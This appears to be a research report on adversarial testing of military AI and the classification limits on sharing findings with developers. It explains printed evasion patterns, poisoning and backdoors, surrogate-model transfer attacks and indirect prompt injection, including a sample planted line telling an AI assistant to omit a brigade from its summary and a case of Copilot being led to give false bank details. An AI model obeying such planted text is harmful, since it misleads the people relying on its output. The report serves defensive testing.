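# Adversarial testing of defence AI and the limits on sharing information with commercial developers

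## What adversarial testing of defence AI is, and why secrecy complicates it

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means testing a system by attacking it as a capable opponent would. Defence organisations use it on AI-enabled systems, from drones that pick out vehicles to software that summarises intelligence reports. The testers are called the red team, and the sensors, data pipeline and model they attack together make up the system under test. The aim is to find weaknesses so that they can be repaired before an enemy finds them. A company often makes the repairs, because the commercial sector develops much of the technology underlying military AI, as *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out. The company that built the model or system is called the developer. Problems arise when the red team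 has to share its findings with the developer.

Suppose a red team is testing a surveillance drone that uses an object detector, a model that locates and labels objects in images. The team lays a printed pattern over the roof of a van, and when the drone flies past, the detector labels the van a tree. The developer's engineers want the frames on which the detector failed so that they can fix it. But the frames came from a camera whose resolution is secret, and the red team chose the pattern because an intelligence report described an enemy unit using something like it. None of the engineers holds a security clearance, the government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets, so they may learn only that the detector sometimes misses vans.

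The case is invented, but its parts are real. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study that the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) published in April 2025, describes printable patterns that the British company Advai developed with the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, gives the van and the tree as an example, and adds that the newer patterns can resemble ones already in use, so that nothing on the vehicle looks odd. The case study is evidence that the attack exists, but it gives no success rates.

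In 2018 the US Defense Department exempted information about Project Maven, its programme for applying AI to drone footage, from public records requests. Hershman (2018) reasoned in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* that the information would let an adversary identify capabilities and vulnerabilities. The exemption covers training data, labelling procedures, test and evaluation, performance metrics and retraining, which is nearly everything an engineer would want in order to fix a detector. Contractors can still receive such information under contract.

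### Models, weights and inference

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference means using the finished model on new data, normally without changing the weights. The engineers in the drone case want the frames on which the model failed because a common fix is to label such frames correctly, add them to the training set and train the model again.

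The weights are sensitive too, because they help an attacker find changes to an image that fool the model. Call the model *f*, its weights *w* and an image *x*. Training searches for the *w* that makes *f*(*x*; *w*) correct across many images. An attacker can instead hold *w* fixed and search for a small change *δ* that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*) wrong, while a person looking at the picture still sees a van. Because image values vary continuously, someone who has the weights can calculate directly which changes affect the output most. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box and one with little or none black-box. Black-box attacks are harder to build but closer to what most enemies could manage.

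The same taxonomy separates predictive from generative AI. The drone's detector is predictive because it sorts sensor data into categories, and a tester who knows what was on the ground can count its mistakes. Generative models produce new content. The most relevant here are large language models, which write text in reply to text. Organisations increasingly connect these models to document stores and to tools that act on other systems. Their output is harder to score, because a summary can be fluent and mostly accurate but wrong about the most important military unit.

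### The main kinds of attack

The printed pattern is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input during use without changing the model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training examples or tampers with the model directly. A supplier further up the chain may be well placed to do this. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, then presents that trigger in the field. Until then, the model can behave normally and pass tests that don't include the trigger.

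Other attacks are used to obtain information. In model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, the attacker learns about a model's internals, sometimes only by querying it and studying the answers. In data extraction, the attacker seeks the model's training data. The attacker may recover the content itself or only establish that a particular record was in the training set, which could still be damaging if the record is a photograph from a secret site. Researchers have measured how much models leak this way, mostly on civilian data.

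Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and working material as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document the model will process. An intercepted message might contain a line directing any AI assistant to leave a certain brigade out of its summary. This is called indirect prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues list it as a threat to a system's availability, the integrity of its output and the privacy of its data. They also note that no formal security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can undo them, so passing one round of red teaming is only weak evidence that a system is secure.

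### How it differs from ordinary testing

In an ordinary performance test, engineers run a model on a sample of the conditions they expect and report an average. If a drone's detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles in the test, the engineers can expect it to miss about one in twenty in use, as long as nobody is deliberately choosing what the drone sees. But an opponent who discovers a paint scheme that hides vehicles from the detector will put it on every vehicle, and the average will no longer predict how many the detector misses.

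Weather and unfamiliar terrain also degrade models, and much research has addressed that problem. DARPA's *SABER*, the page of a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency is building an exemplary red team, distinguishes such drift from deliberate manipulation. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. But they have mostly shown this in controlled conditions, and DARPA describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Those risks could be smaller or larger than the research suggests. Laboratory researchers usually have complete control of the data and full access to the model, which an enemy would lack, so their results may overstate the danger. However, Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has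 fully explored what an adversary could do by combining attacks, and that no well-developed capability exists for assessing the AI-enabled systems already deployed.

People disagree about how much the term red teaming should cover. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, defines it as third-party evaluation of safety and security, one part of the testing and validation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) finds current practice too narrow and argues that red teams should challenge a project's assumptions from its inception and examine whole systems as well as models. It traces the idea to the Prussian army's war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. It also reports a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing,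 typically in controlled environments and with the developer's collaboration. This definition is awkward for defence because secrecy puts that collaboration in doubt. Secrecy also makes system-level testing harder, because the developer may know the model thoroughly but never have seen the sensor feed or the mission.

### Classification, clearances and need-to-know

The United States has three levels of classified information, which the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order is still in force. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a 2026 post from the Information Security Oversight Office (the part of the National Archives that oversees the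 classification system), cites it as the governing text. Officials may classify information about the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, so the fact that a certain pattern blinds a certain detector can be classified, even if the pattern was made on an office printer.

Britain also has three tiers, but its lowest covers ordinary government business. Under the UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, updated in August 2024, OFFICIAL covers most public-sector information, whose compromise would do moderate damage at worst. SECRET is for material whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, and TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material that directly supports national security. Staff add the marking -SENSITIVE to some OFFICIAL information, but this is not a fourth tier. The move from OFFICIAL to SECRET matters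 most in practice for a small AI company, because SECRET requires secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure, which an ordinary cloud account does not provide.

The closest US equivalent of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is information below the classified levels that laws, regulations or government-wide policies still require agencies to protect. In guidance of September 2026, ISOO (2026) says that when a prime contractor's work requires access to CUI, the agency must explain, among other things, which government-supplied material is CUI and how to identify CUI that the contractor itself produces. CUI produced by the contractor could include a developer's own notes on a failed test. In an earlier notice, from March, ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that connects to the internet, to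 infrastructure outside the agency's control or to any environment without the right accreditation or protection. A government red team therefore cannot test a company's public chatbot by entering such material into it.

Security clearances are granted to individuals. Under the Obama administration's order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Agencies must establish the need for access before they begin clearance procedures, so a company cannot readily get extra engineers cleared in case a test goes badly. Cleared people also need accredited rooms and networks to work in. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, 44 per cent of respondents in a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, ranked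 access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The survey covered government work in general, not AI testing specifically. The article also describes time-pressed contracting officers who consider only vendors that already have such access.

Need-to-know, the narrower test, is a determination within the executive branch that a person requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. An engineer repairing a military detector could well qualify to see the failed frames but not the intelligence report behind the pattern. The rule is hard to apply to language models. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), points out that an analyst working on Iraq has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese weapons, yet an assistant trained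 on everything could answer questions about both. Raymond has an interest in the problem because his company sells a remedy, but the problem follows from the rule itself.

In March 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that the Pentagon was considering going further by letting AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. If this becomes normal practice, developers will regularly have to fix models trained on data that most of their engineers have never seen.

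### Three parties and their secrets

| | Holds | Needs | May not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence organisation | Mission data, intelligence on enemies, experience of the system in use | A system that survives attack, and enough technical detail to judge it | Classified information to anyone without clearance and need-to-know; CUI outside its rules; company secrets it received in confidence |
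| Red team | Attack methods, the record of what worked | Access to the system under test, and a realistic picture of the enemy | Secrets borrowed from either side; findings, except to authorised recipients |
| Developer | Weights, code, training methods, engineers who know the model | The failed inputs, or a description good enough to reproduce the failure | Government secrets it receives; user data it has promised to protect |

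The developer's row leaves out information that a company may lawfully share but would rather not. Weights can be very expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model or search it for weaknesses. Training methods are trade secrets. A red team that wants to run a white-box test asks for much of this information, and if the red team is a private firm, as Advai is, the developer may see it as a possible competitor. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Defense Department's strategies for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems "conflicted".

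A defence AI system often has several developers. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which, as German reports, ran the secure platform and the cloud. The firm that knows the model's weights may not be able to see the system in which the model fails. Such arrangements can also end abruptly. In early 2026 Anthropic demanded assurances that its products would not power domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred agencies and contractors from dealing with it. A court found the measures unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction. By September, however, the Pentagon was about to move its classified work elsewhere, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A replacement developer's model has different weights, and officials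 must decide which of the earlier test findings its engineers may see.

A presidential order of June 2026 directs agencies to create a classified process for benchmarking advanced models, centred on their cyber capabilities, The American Bazaar reported that month. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies would be handing over unreleased products for comparison with a standard whose details they may not be allowed to know.

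Contracts presumably settle some of these questions, but few outsiders have read them. The news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026) described the records that September in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

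## From threat intelligence to a test plan

A red team cannot try every attack on every part of a system, so it first has to decide which attacker to imitate. It records this in a threat model, which states what the assumed attacker wants, knows, can reach and has the resources to do. Much of this should come from intelligence. Defence ministries publish very little about how their testers turn intelligence reports into tests. Banking has a much fuller public description in TIBER-EU, a framework run by the European Central Bank (ECB) under which private companies attack banks' live systems with methods copied from real attackers. Its steps suit defence quite well, but its handling of secrets is much less suitable.

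### From a report to an opponent

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), a bank hires a company, called an intelligence provider, to study its likely attackers. The provider first works out which of the bank's functions matter and why anyone would want to disrupt them. It then ranks possible attackers by intent and capability, argues from evidence why each would target a particular function, and explains why it left other attackers out. After that, it turns to the attackers' methods. In the guidance's sample passage, a hacking group working for an unnamed country has put a neighbouring state's payment processor out of action for two weeks and now has orders to find a way into European payment firms.

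A defence analyst could work in the same order. We can extend the previous section's invented case, in which a drone's detector labelled a van a tree, with an invented file on the enemy brigade the drone watches. A prisoner says that the brigade loses supply trucks to artillery whenever drones find them unloading. In an intercepted call, a sergeant says that the third sheet works until about ten. A source in the brigade's workshop reports a wide-format printer, two conscripts who studied computer science, and a crashed drone of the same type with its camera intact and its memory burnt out.

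The analyst can now fill in most of the threat model. The brigade wants to hide trucks for the two hours that unloading takes and has no interest in stealing the model. It has two competent programmers, public software, a printer and enough money for a shop-bought quadcopter. The programmers know the camera, so they know roughly what the detector's images look like, but they don't have the weights and can't query the model. The sergeant's remark suggests that the pattern depends on low sun, but it may not mean that, since the third sheet could be an ordinary camouflage net. A careful analyst marks which entries rest on evidence and which are guesses.

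The threat model also narrows down where to attack. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for companies interested in DARPA's red-teaming programme, marks eight points at which someone could interfere with a battlefield AI system. An attacker could:

- alter the surroundings so that the system later trains on misleading pictures
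- manipulate the sensors
- corrupt the feed from the sensors to the data store
- break into the database and poison the data
- tamper with the model itself
- degrade the feed on which the deployed model works
- probe the model to extract information about it or its training data
- show it a backdoor trigger or an adversarial pattern.

The invented brigade can reach the last of these, and perhaps the first. If the drone's operators send their footage back for retraining and someone labels the covered trucks as trees, the trick will affect the next model as well.

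### The chain of actions and the measure

The next step is to put the attacker's actions in order. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks testers to describe, for each scenario, the simulated attacker and its motives, the target system, each expected path of attack and the controls that keep the test safe. Testers also list "flags", the concrete objectives they must reach. The brigade's programmers might download public aerial photographs, train their own detector on them, calculate a pattern that fools it, print the pattern, check it from their quadcopter and spread it over a truck before dawn. The red team has to copy the brigade's limits as well as its steps, because a team with a supercomputer and six months to prepare would be simulating a different enemy.

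The plan also needs a measure of success. TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail, because the ECB wants banks to learn from them. A defence organisation often has to decide whether to field a system, and for that it needs a threshold. Bastian's briefing offers part of one. Let *B* be the system's performance without an attack and *N* its performance under attack. The ratio *P* = *N*/*B* is then the share of performance that survives. The briefing combines *P* with the time *T* and the cost *C* of producing the attack effect, both normalised, into a score for the red team:

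*R* = 1 / (*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*)

The three *θ*s express how much each item matters and add up to one. A high *R* means that the red team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. This works for the programme's ground vehicle, where *B* and *N* are average speeds. For its drone, the slides use the mission failure rate as *N*. Taken literally, that would lower the team's score as its attacks improved, so Bastian presumably means the success rate under attack. In either case, *R* measures how well the red team did, not whether the vehicle is good enough.

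Suppose the invented drone makes 50 passes over a truck in each of three conditions. It reports the bare truck 45 times, the truck under a plain sheet 40 times and the truck under the printed sheet 18 times. *P* is 0.36/0.90, or 0.4. The test includes a plain sheet because any tarpaulin hides a truck a little, and without that comparison the team would attribute the whole loss to the pattern. Suppose also that the drone fails if it keeps less than half its normal performance, which here means reporting fewer than 45 per cent of trucks under the printed sheet. The measured rate of 36 per cent is below that threshold, but with only 50 passes the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 24 and 50 per cent. If the measured rate stayed the same, about 150 passes would be enough to establish a failure. The team should set the threshold and the number of passes before the first flight,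 so that the results cannot influence either choice.

### What a public catalogue supplies

A red team can draw on ATLAS to build its attack chains. ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aim at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving it). The July version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the combined total at about 170 in the May 2026 release.

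ATLAS has entries for every step in the brigade's chain: acquiring public datasets, creating a proxy model (a stand-in for the target), crafting adversarial data and evading a model. Its entry on physical countermeasures covers printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs for disrupting a sensor. These shared names are useful when the intelligence is secret, because a red team can tell a developer to prepare for a specific technique without saying which enemy uses it.

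MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. Feasible means it has worked in research, Demonstrated means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and Realized means real attackers have used it. MITRE rates physical countermeasures as Demonstrated. The labels don't include success rates, so a technique that works one time in twenty can have the same label as one that nearly always works.

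The catalogue reflects the attacks its contributors see. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits 16 companies with helping in the latest phase, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Several are banks, and others sell software, security or telecommunications. Booz Allen Hamilton does a great deal of defence work, but most of the others have civilian businesses to protect. The project also produced its first guidance on emulating attacks, starting with prompt injections against organisations' chatbots. ATLAS will not include a technique that one army has tried on one front and that only one intelligence service knows about.

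Intelligence fills that gap. A tester learns from ATLAS that attackers might use a printed pattern or a laser pointer, but only the file on the brigade shows which of the two it owns, how skilled its programmers are and what they have salvaged from a crash. But intelligence mostly describes what an enemy has already done, so the ECB lets one of the chosen scenarios be a "scenario X", a forward-looking attack that need not rest on evidence about any actual attacker. In the drone test, scenario X might be a sheet that works all day.

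### How banks pass threat reports to private testers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant financial institutions to undergo intelligence-led testing at least every three years, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how threat intelligence becomes a plan for testing a bank. A country may first produce a general report on threats to its financial sector, which the national intelligence agency may review. An intelligence provider hired by the bank then spends four to six weeks turning this and its own research into a report on that bank. The report includes a longlist of scenarios, normally at least six. The bank's control team, the few employees who know about the test, picks three or more, which together must cover a service going down,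 data being corrupted and confidential information getting out. The testers, usually from an outside firm, take two to three weeks to write a plan and then attack for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders learn of the test only when the attack is over.

Contracts require the provider and the testers to meet security standards at least as strict as the bank's own, follow rules on destroying data and reporting breaches, and keep the results confidential. Everyone refers to the bank by a code name. Within the bank, the control team works on a need-to-know basis, and its members may sign non-disclosure agreements.

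Defence could borrow most of this, but not the kind of threat report that banks use. A private company writes the bank's report from open sources, criminal marketplaces, human contacts and whatever the bank tells it. An intelligence agency may contribute, but only to the general report, which the ECB recommends sharing widely across the sector. The information that mainly needs protecting is therefore the bank's list of weaknesses, and a contract can protect it. A military threat report may be more sensitive than the weaknesses it helps to find, and a confidentiality clause cannot replace a clearance. A ministry could still split its report in two as banks do, with a general report for every developer and a specific one for cleared testers.

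DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the British government's science and technology department, found that commercial red teams invest heavily in copying real attackers, but only as far as commercial costs allow. The researchers approached 294 organisations and interviewed 18, so the finding is rough. Still, it points to a limit of the method, since a hostile state can spend years on a target that a hired team has twelve weeks to attack.

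### When the threat report is more secret than the system

The drone in the example might be an unclassified commercial model, but the file on the brigade could easily be Top Secret because it would expose its sources, a tapped telephone and a man in a workshop. A test plan that repeats the file's contents becomes as secret as the file, so most of the people who could carry out the test are not allowed to read it. The usual solution is to sanitise the file by removing or generalising details until it can go to people with a lower clearance or none. The table continues the invented example.

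| | Full report | Sanitised version | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A named brigade and its workshop | A ground force | The team has to guess at skill and budget |
| Method | The third printed sheet | Printed coverings | The team designs its own pattern, which may be better or worse |
| Conditions | Works until about ten | Left out | The team may fly at noon |
| Knowledge | A crashed drone with an intact camera | Some familiarity with the sensor | The team cannot tell how good the enemy's stand-in model is |

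Omitting the time of day does the most harm. Only the intercepted call contains it, so the officer who sanitises the report has a strong reason to remove it. The red team then flies at noon, finds that the drone copes well, and tells the developer that printed coverings are a minor problem. A vague report can therefore produce a false all-clear, which is worse than no result. The testers also cannot judge how reliable the information is. They do not know that the story of the third sheet rests on one overheard remark, and they have nobody to ask. In TIBER-EU, by contrast, the ECB encourages the intelligence provider to keep working with the testers during the attack and to pass on anything new.

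A cleared officer who has read the full file could review the plan and tell the team to fly in the morning without giving a reason. But if a test range puts printed sheets on trucks and flies over them only before ten, the range staff, the contractor's pilots and anyone with a satellite overhead can work out that someone knows about the morning sheets. If the brigade found out, it would change the pattern and start questioning people in the workshop. The repair carries a similar risk, because the enemy could shoot down an updated drone and find that its detector now recognises the third sheet and no other.

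One remedy is to hide the real scenario among decoys. If the team tests six patterns, each at several times of day, an observer with no other information has a one-in-six chance of picking the pattern that came from the secret file. The decoys require more flying hours. At 150 passes per pattern, six patterns need 900, before counting the different times of day, and a team short of money will be tempted to skip the decoys.

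Public documents don't show how often any of this happens. Bastian's chart of the SABER teams marks a "classified tear line" and a "CUI tear line". In intelligence reports, a tear line separates restricted text from a version that is safe to share more widely. The chart shows that the programme's planners expected the problem, but it doesn't show what information they allow across either line.

### White, grey, black and hidden boxes

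The threat model's entry on knowledge determines the red team's access level, or how much it may know about the system. According to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, white-box access includes the architecture, the weights and the set of categories the model uses. A grey-box team has part of this, perhaps the architecture and some training images. A black-box team can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A hidden-box team can only put things in front of the camera and infer from the enemy's behaviour whether they worked. The brigade has close to hidden-box access, though the salvaged camera gives it a little more. SABER's planners also distinguish several access levels.

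Without the model's weights, a black-box attacker cannot calculate which changes to an image matter most and has to find them by experiment. A colour image 640 pixels square contains 1,228,800 values, so testing each one slightly higher and then slightly lower would take about 2.5 million queries to improve the adversarial pattern once. Better methods change many values at once and need far fewer queries, but an owner who limits or monitors queries can still make the attack slow and easy to notice.

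A hidden-box attacker cannot query the real detector, *f*, so it needs a surrogate, *g*, a stand-in model that it controls. The attacker has *g*'s weights, so it can calculate a change *δ* to a picture *x* that makes *g*(*x* + *δ*) wrong. It then hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is wrong too. Attacks can transfer because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. The transfer rate is the share of attacks fooling *g* that also fool *f*.

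MITRE lists three ways an attacker can get a surrogate model: train one on data and designs that resemble the target's, query the target many times and train a copy on its outputs, or take a ready-made model. MITRE rates the first two as Demonstrated and the third as only Feasible. It also notes that organisations often train publicly available architectures on private data, so an attacker who learns which architecture a target uses can build a closer surrogate.

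Some experiments in MITRE's catalogue show that attackers can succeed with little access to their target. In one, researchers at the security firm Zenity developed malicious prompts by trial and error on their own copy of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They then emailed the result to a user at another organisation, where Copilot indexed the message and would offer false bank details to anyone who asked for the real ones. In another, researchers tested prompts on the public interface of the model behind an email assistant before attacking the assistant itself. Both attacks transferred easily because the surrogate was the same product as the target. MITRE's entries don't record how many attempts failed. A third group needed no access to any model. It bought expired web addresses that a large public dataset still pointed to, which would have let it replace the pictures there, and showed that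 poisoning as little as 0.01 per cent of the data was enough for an attack to succeed.

The first two cases matter for defence organisations that use commercial language models. An enemy who cannot reach a classified network may be able to buy a subscription to a model closely related to the one running on it. A military detector is harder to imitate because its developer may have trained it on images from a secret camera, perhaps an infrared one, while the enemy's surrogate was trained on public colour photographs. Laboratory transfer rates are a poor guide here because, as Bastian notes, most academic work ignores physically feasible attacks and the system around the model.

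A red team that has the weights can measure the difference by designing one pattern with the real weights and another with only a surrogate, then flying the drone over both. Suppose the printed sheet in the invented test, which cut detection to 36 per cent, was designed with a surrogate, and a sheet designed with the real weights cuts it to 10 per cent. The 26-point gap is the protection the drone currently gets because the brigade doesn't have the real weights.

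### Whether white-box results overstate the danger

Critics of white-box testing would say that the 10 per cent figure applies only to an enemy who doesn't exist, because the brigade doesn't have the model's weights. They would add that spending money on defeating a perfect attacker leaves the developer less to spend on the real one. Majumdar and colleagues give this view some support, observing that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

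The brigade has no weights yet, but the next drone to crash may have its memory intact. Models also leak from the organisations that build them. In a case that MITRE records, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet. An outsider could have altered the contents of about 70 per cent of them. The registries held 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognising objects, and the researchers had full access to them. In another case, a researcher registered an account in a company's name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and employees who thought it was genuine joined and uploaded private models. Neither case involved a military network, where security should be tighter, but the commercial firms that supply defence organisations also work outside those networks.

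Cryptographers have a more general reply. They design a cipher assuming the enemy has the full design, and keep secret only a key that is easy to change. A model's weights would make a bad key, because changing them means retraining the model, and a pattern that transfers between models may well fool the new one too.

An ECB rule deals with much of this disagreement. A bank may give its testers inside information if an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and without legal or ethical limits. If the testers get stuck, they may also receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, which everyone involved logs. The bank may not hand them the flags or switch off its security controls. By this standard, a red team should have the model weights from a drone that flies over enemy territory, because the enemy will eventually recover one. The case for sharing weights is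 weaker when the model never leaves a guarded data centre, although an insider could still copy it.

Recording what access the testers had matters as much as the access itself. A report that the drone missed nine trucks in ten means little without a note that the testers had the weights, and a commander who wants to know what will happen next month needs the surrogate figure. But the white-box test is better for finding faults. If a team with full access fails to fool the detector, that is fairly good evidence that the brigade will fail too, whereas a hidden-box team may have failed only because it ran out of time. That evidence covers only the model, not the camera, the flying height or the operator.

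## Simulations and field exercises

Once a red team has a test plan, it has to choose where to carry it out. It can run the test entirely in a computer simulation, or connect parts of the real system to the simulation, which engineers call hardware in the loop. It can also fly the real drone over a closed range, or join a field exercise in which soldiers use the system much as they would in war. Each setting is more realistic than the one before, and usually more expensive.

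In the invented case of the brigade that hides its trucks under printed sheets, the team runs a digital simulation by pasting the pattern onto pictures of trucks and running the detector on them. The team can try 100,000 variants overnight, but only in the light and from the angles that somebody has programmed. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the team sets up the drone's own camera and onboard computer in a laboratory and shows the camera rendered scenes on a screen. This test includes the effects of the camera's automatic exposure, video compression and the frames that a small computer drops when it is busy.

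A test on a closed range uses a real truck in real sunlight, and the crew can repeat the same pass until it has the 150 it needs. A field exercise also includes the operators, who may notice a truck that the detector missed, and the pipeline that turns footage into training data for the following month. But commanders will not hold up an exercise so that a drone can repeat the same pass 150 times.

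| Setting | What it can show | What it costs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | Whether an attack can fool the model at all | Computing time, and the work of building a faithful simulator | Nothing to an onlooker, but weights, camera data and attack patterns sit together in files that someone could copy |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the attack survives the real camera and processor | A spare set of equipment and a secure laboratory | Sensor details, to everyone in the laboratory |
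| Closed range | Whether the attack works outdoors at known distances and angles | Flying hours, crews and safety staff | Patterns, vehicles and radio emissions, to range staff and anyone watching or listening nearby |
| Field exercise | Whether the attack changes the outcome of a mission | All of the above, plus the troops' time | Both sides' tactics, to a much larger group |

Teams normally start with simulation and test only the successful attacks outdoors. This saves money, but it can miss attacks that depend on conditions the simulator leaves out. If nobody has programmed a low sun, for example, a sheet that fools the system only until ten in the morning will fail in simulation and never be tested on the range. It is therefore worth testing a few of the failed attacks outdoors as well.

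Public documents reveal little about what this testing costs. When Bastian's programme at DARPA hired BAE Systems in February 2026 to help attack military vehicles and drones, the agency's contracting office chose to reimburse costs instead of paying a fixed price, partly because it had little or no historical data for estimating the work. DARPA routinely uses such contracts for research, so this justification may be boilerplate, but it would still be accurate because hardly anyone has done this kind of testing in the open.

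### Why an attack that works on a screen may fail outdoors

Distance is the easiest obstacle to calculate. Suppose the drone's camera takes images 640 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. At a distance *d*, the image spans 2*d* tan 30°, or about 1.15*d*. From 50 metres, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres, and a sheet measuring 2.5 by 6 metres fills roughly 28 by 67 pixels. From 200 metres, each pixel covers 36 centimetres, and the sheet fills only 7 by 17. A pattern of 20-centimetre squares is visible from 50 metres, but from 200 metres the squares blur into a single average colour.

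The pattern also appears half as long in one direction when the camera is 60 degrees off the perpendicular to the sheet. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can calculate, and glare can hide the colours they do reproduce. Rain darkens the cloth, haze lowers the contrast, and wind folds the cloth in ways the designer did not plan for.

Attackers can prepare for some of this. Instead of finding the change *δ* that fools the detector *f* in one picture *x*, they look for the one that causes the largest average error over many simulated views:

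maximise over *δ*: the average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*)

Here *t* is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting, *y* is the correct label, and *L* measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any single view than one designed for that view alone, but it keeps working as the drone moves. Averaging offers no protection against conditions the designer left out.

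The best-known physical test, which Bastian cites in his briefing to companies, involved road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they took from a moving car. The conditions favoured the attackers, who had access to the model's weights and used a flat sign that faces oncoming traffic.

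A success rate per frame can also overstate how often an attack would hide a vehicle. Suppose a drone raises the alarm if it recognises a truck in at least one of ten frames. If an attack fools the detector in 84.8 per cent of frames and each frame is independent, the truck escapes notice only 0.848¹⁰, or 19 per cent, of the time. Real frames aren't independent, because whatever fools the detector in one is likely to fool it in the next, so the true figure would lie between 19 and 85 per cent. The invented test therefore counted whole passes over the truck.

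In its announcement inviting companies to bid, Bastian's programme treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do and leaves open whether any attack reaches that bound in practice. DARPA gives no figures for how much distance, angle, light or weather weakens an attack on a military camera. An upper bound is reasonable for a printed pattern, which can only lose detail between the computer and the field, but it is less convincing for a whole system. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that people had been "overly focused on the model". Most of the eight points of attack in his briefing lie outside the model, so a laboratory test of the model alone would miss them.

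### SABER's teams and exercises

SABER is DARPA's attempt to measure these effects on real machines. The Pentagon has an established process for testing cybersecurity under realistic conditions, but according to Bastian's briefing, it has no test ground where a red team can combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI, and no organisation with proper guidelines for certifying such a team.

The programme has three technical teams. The first is made up of companies, several of which develop attacks, while one builds a toolkit for using all the attacks together. The second team owns the systems under test, which come from existing DARPA and government research projects. The third is a government team that may include national laboratories and research centres attached to universities. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the companies' tools, and assesses the results. Its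 role in the assessment is a little awkward because the programme's main score measures how well this same team attacks.

DARPA groups the attack methods under the acronym PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare, and the announcement gives examples of most of them. A physical attack might use a glare-resistant printing material that reproduces colours accurately. In a cyber attack, the team might break into a vehicle's computer and copy the model's weights, which it could then use to calculate a better printed pattern. Electronic warfare, which means using the electromagnetic spectrum against an opponent's equipment, might involve emitting signals that distort a sensor's readings so slightly that only the AI goes wrong.

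Every attack has to work through the AI. A team may alter the weights or the sensor data so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not hack the steering itself. Without this rule, the exercises could turn into ordinary hacking contests and reveal little about the AI.

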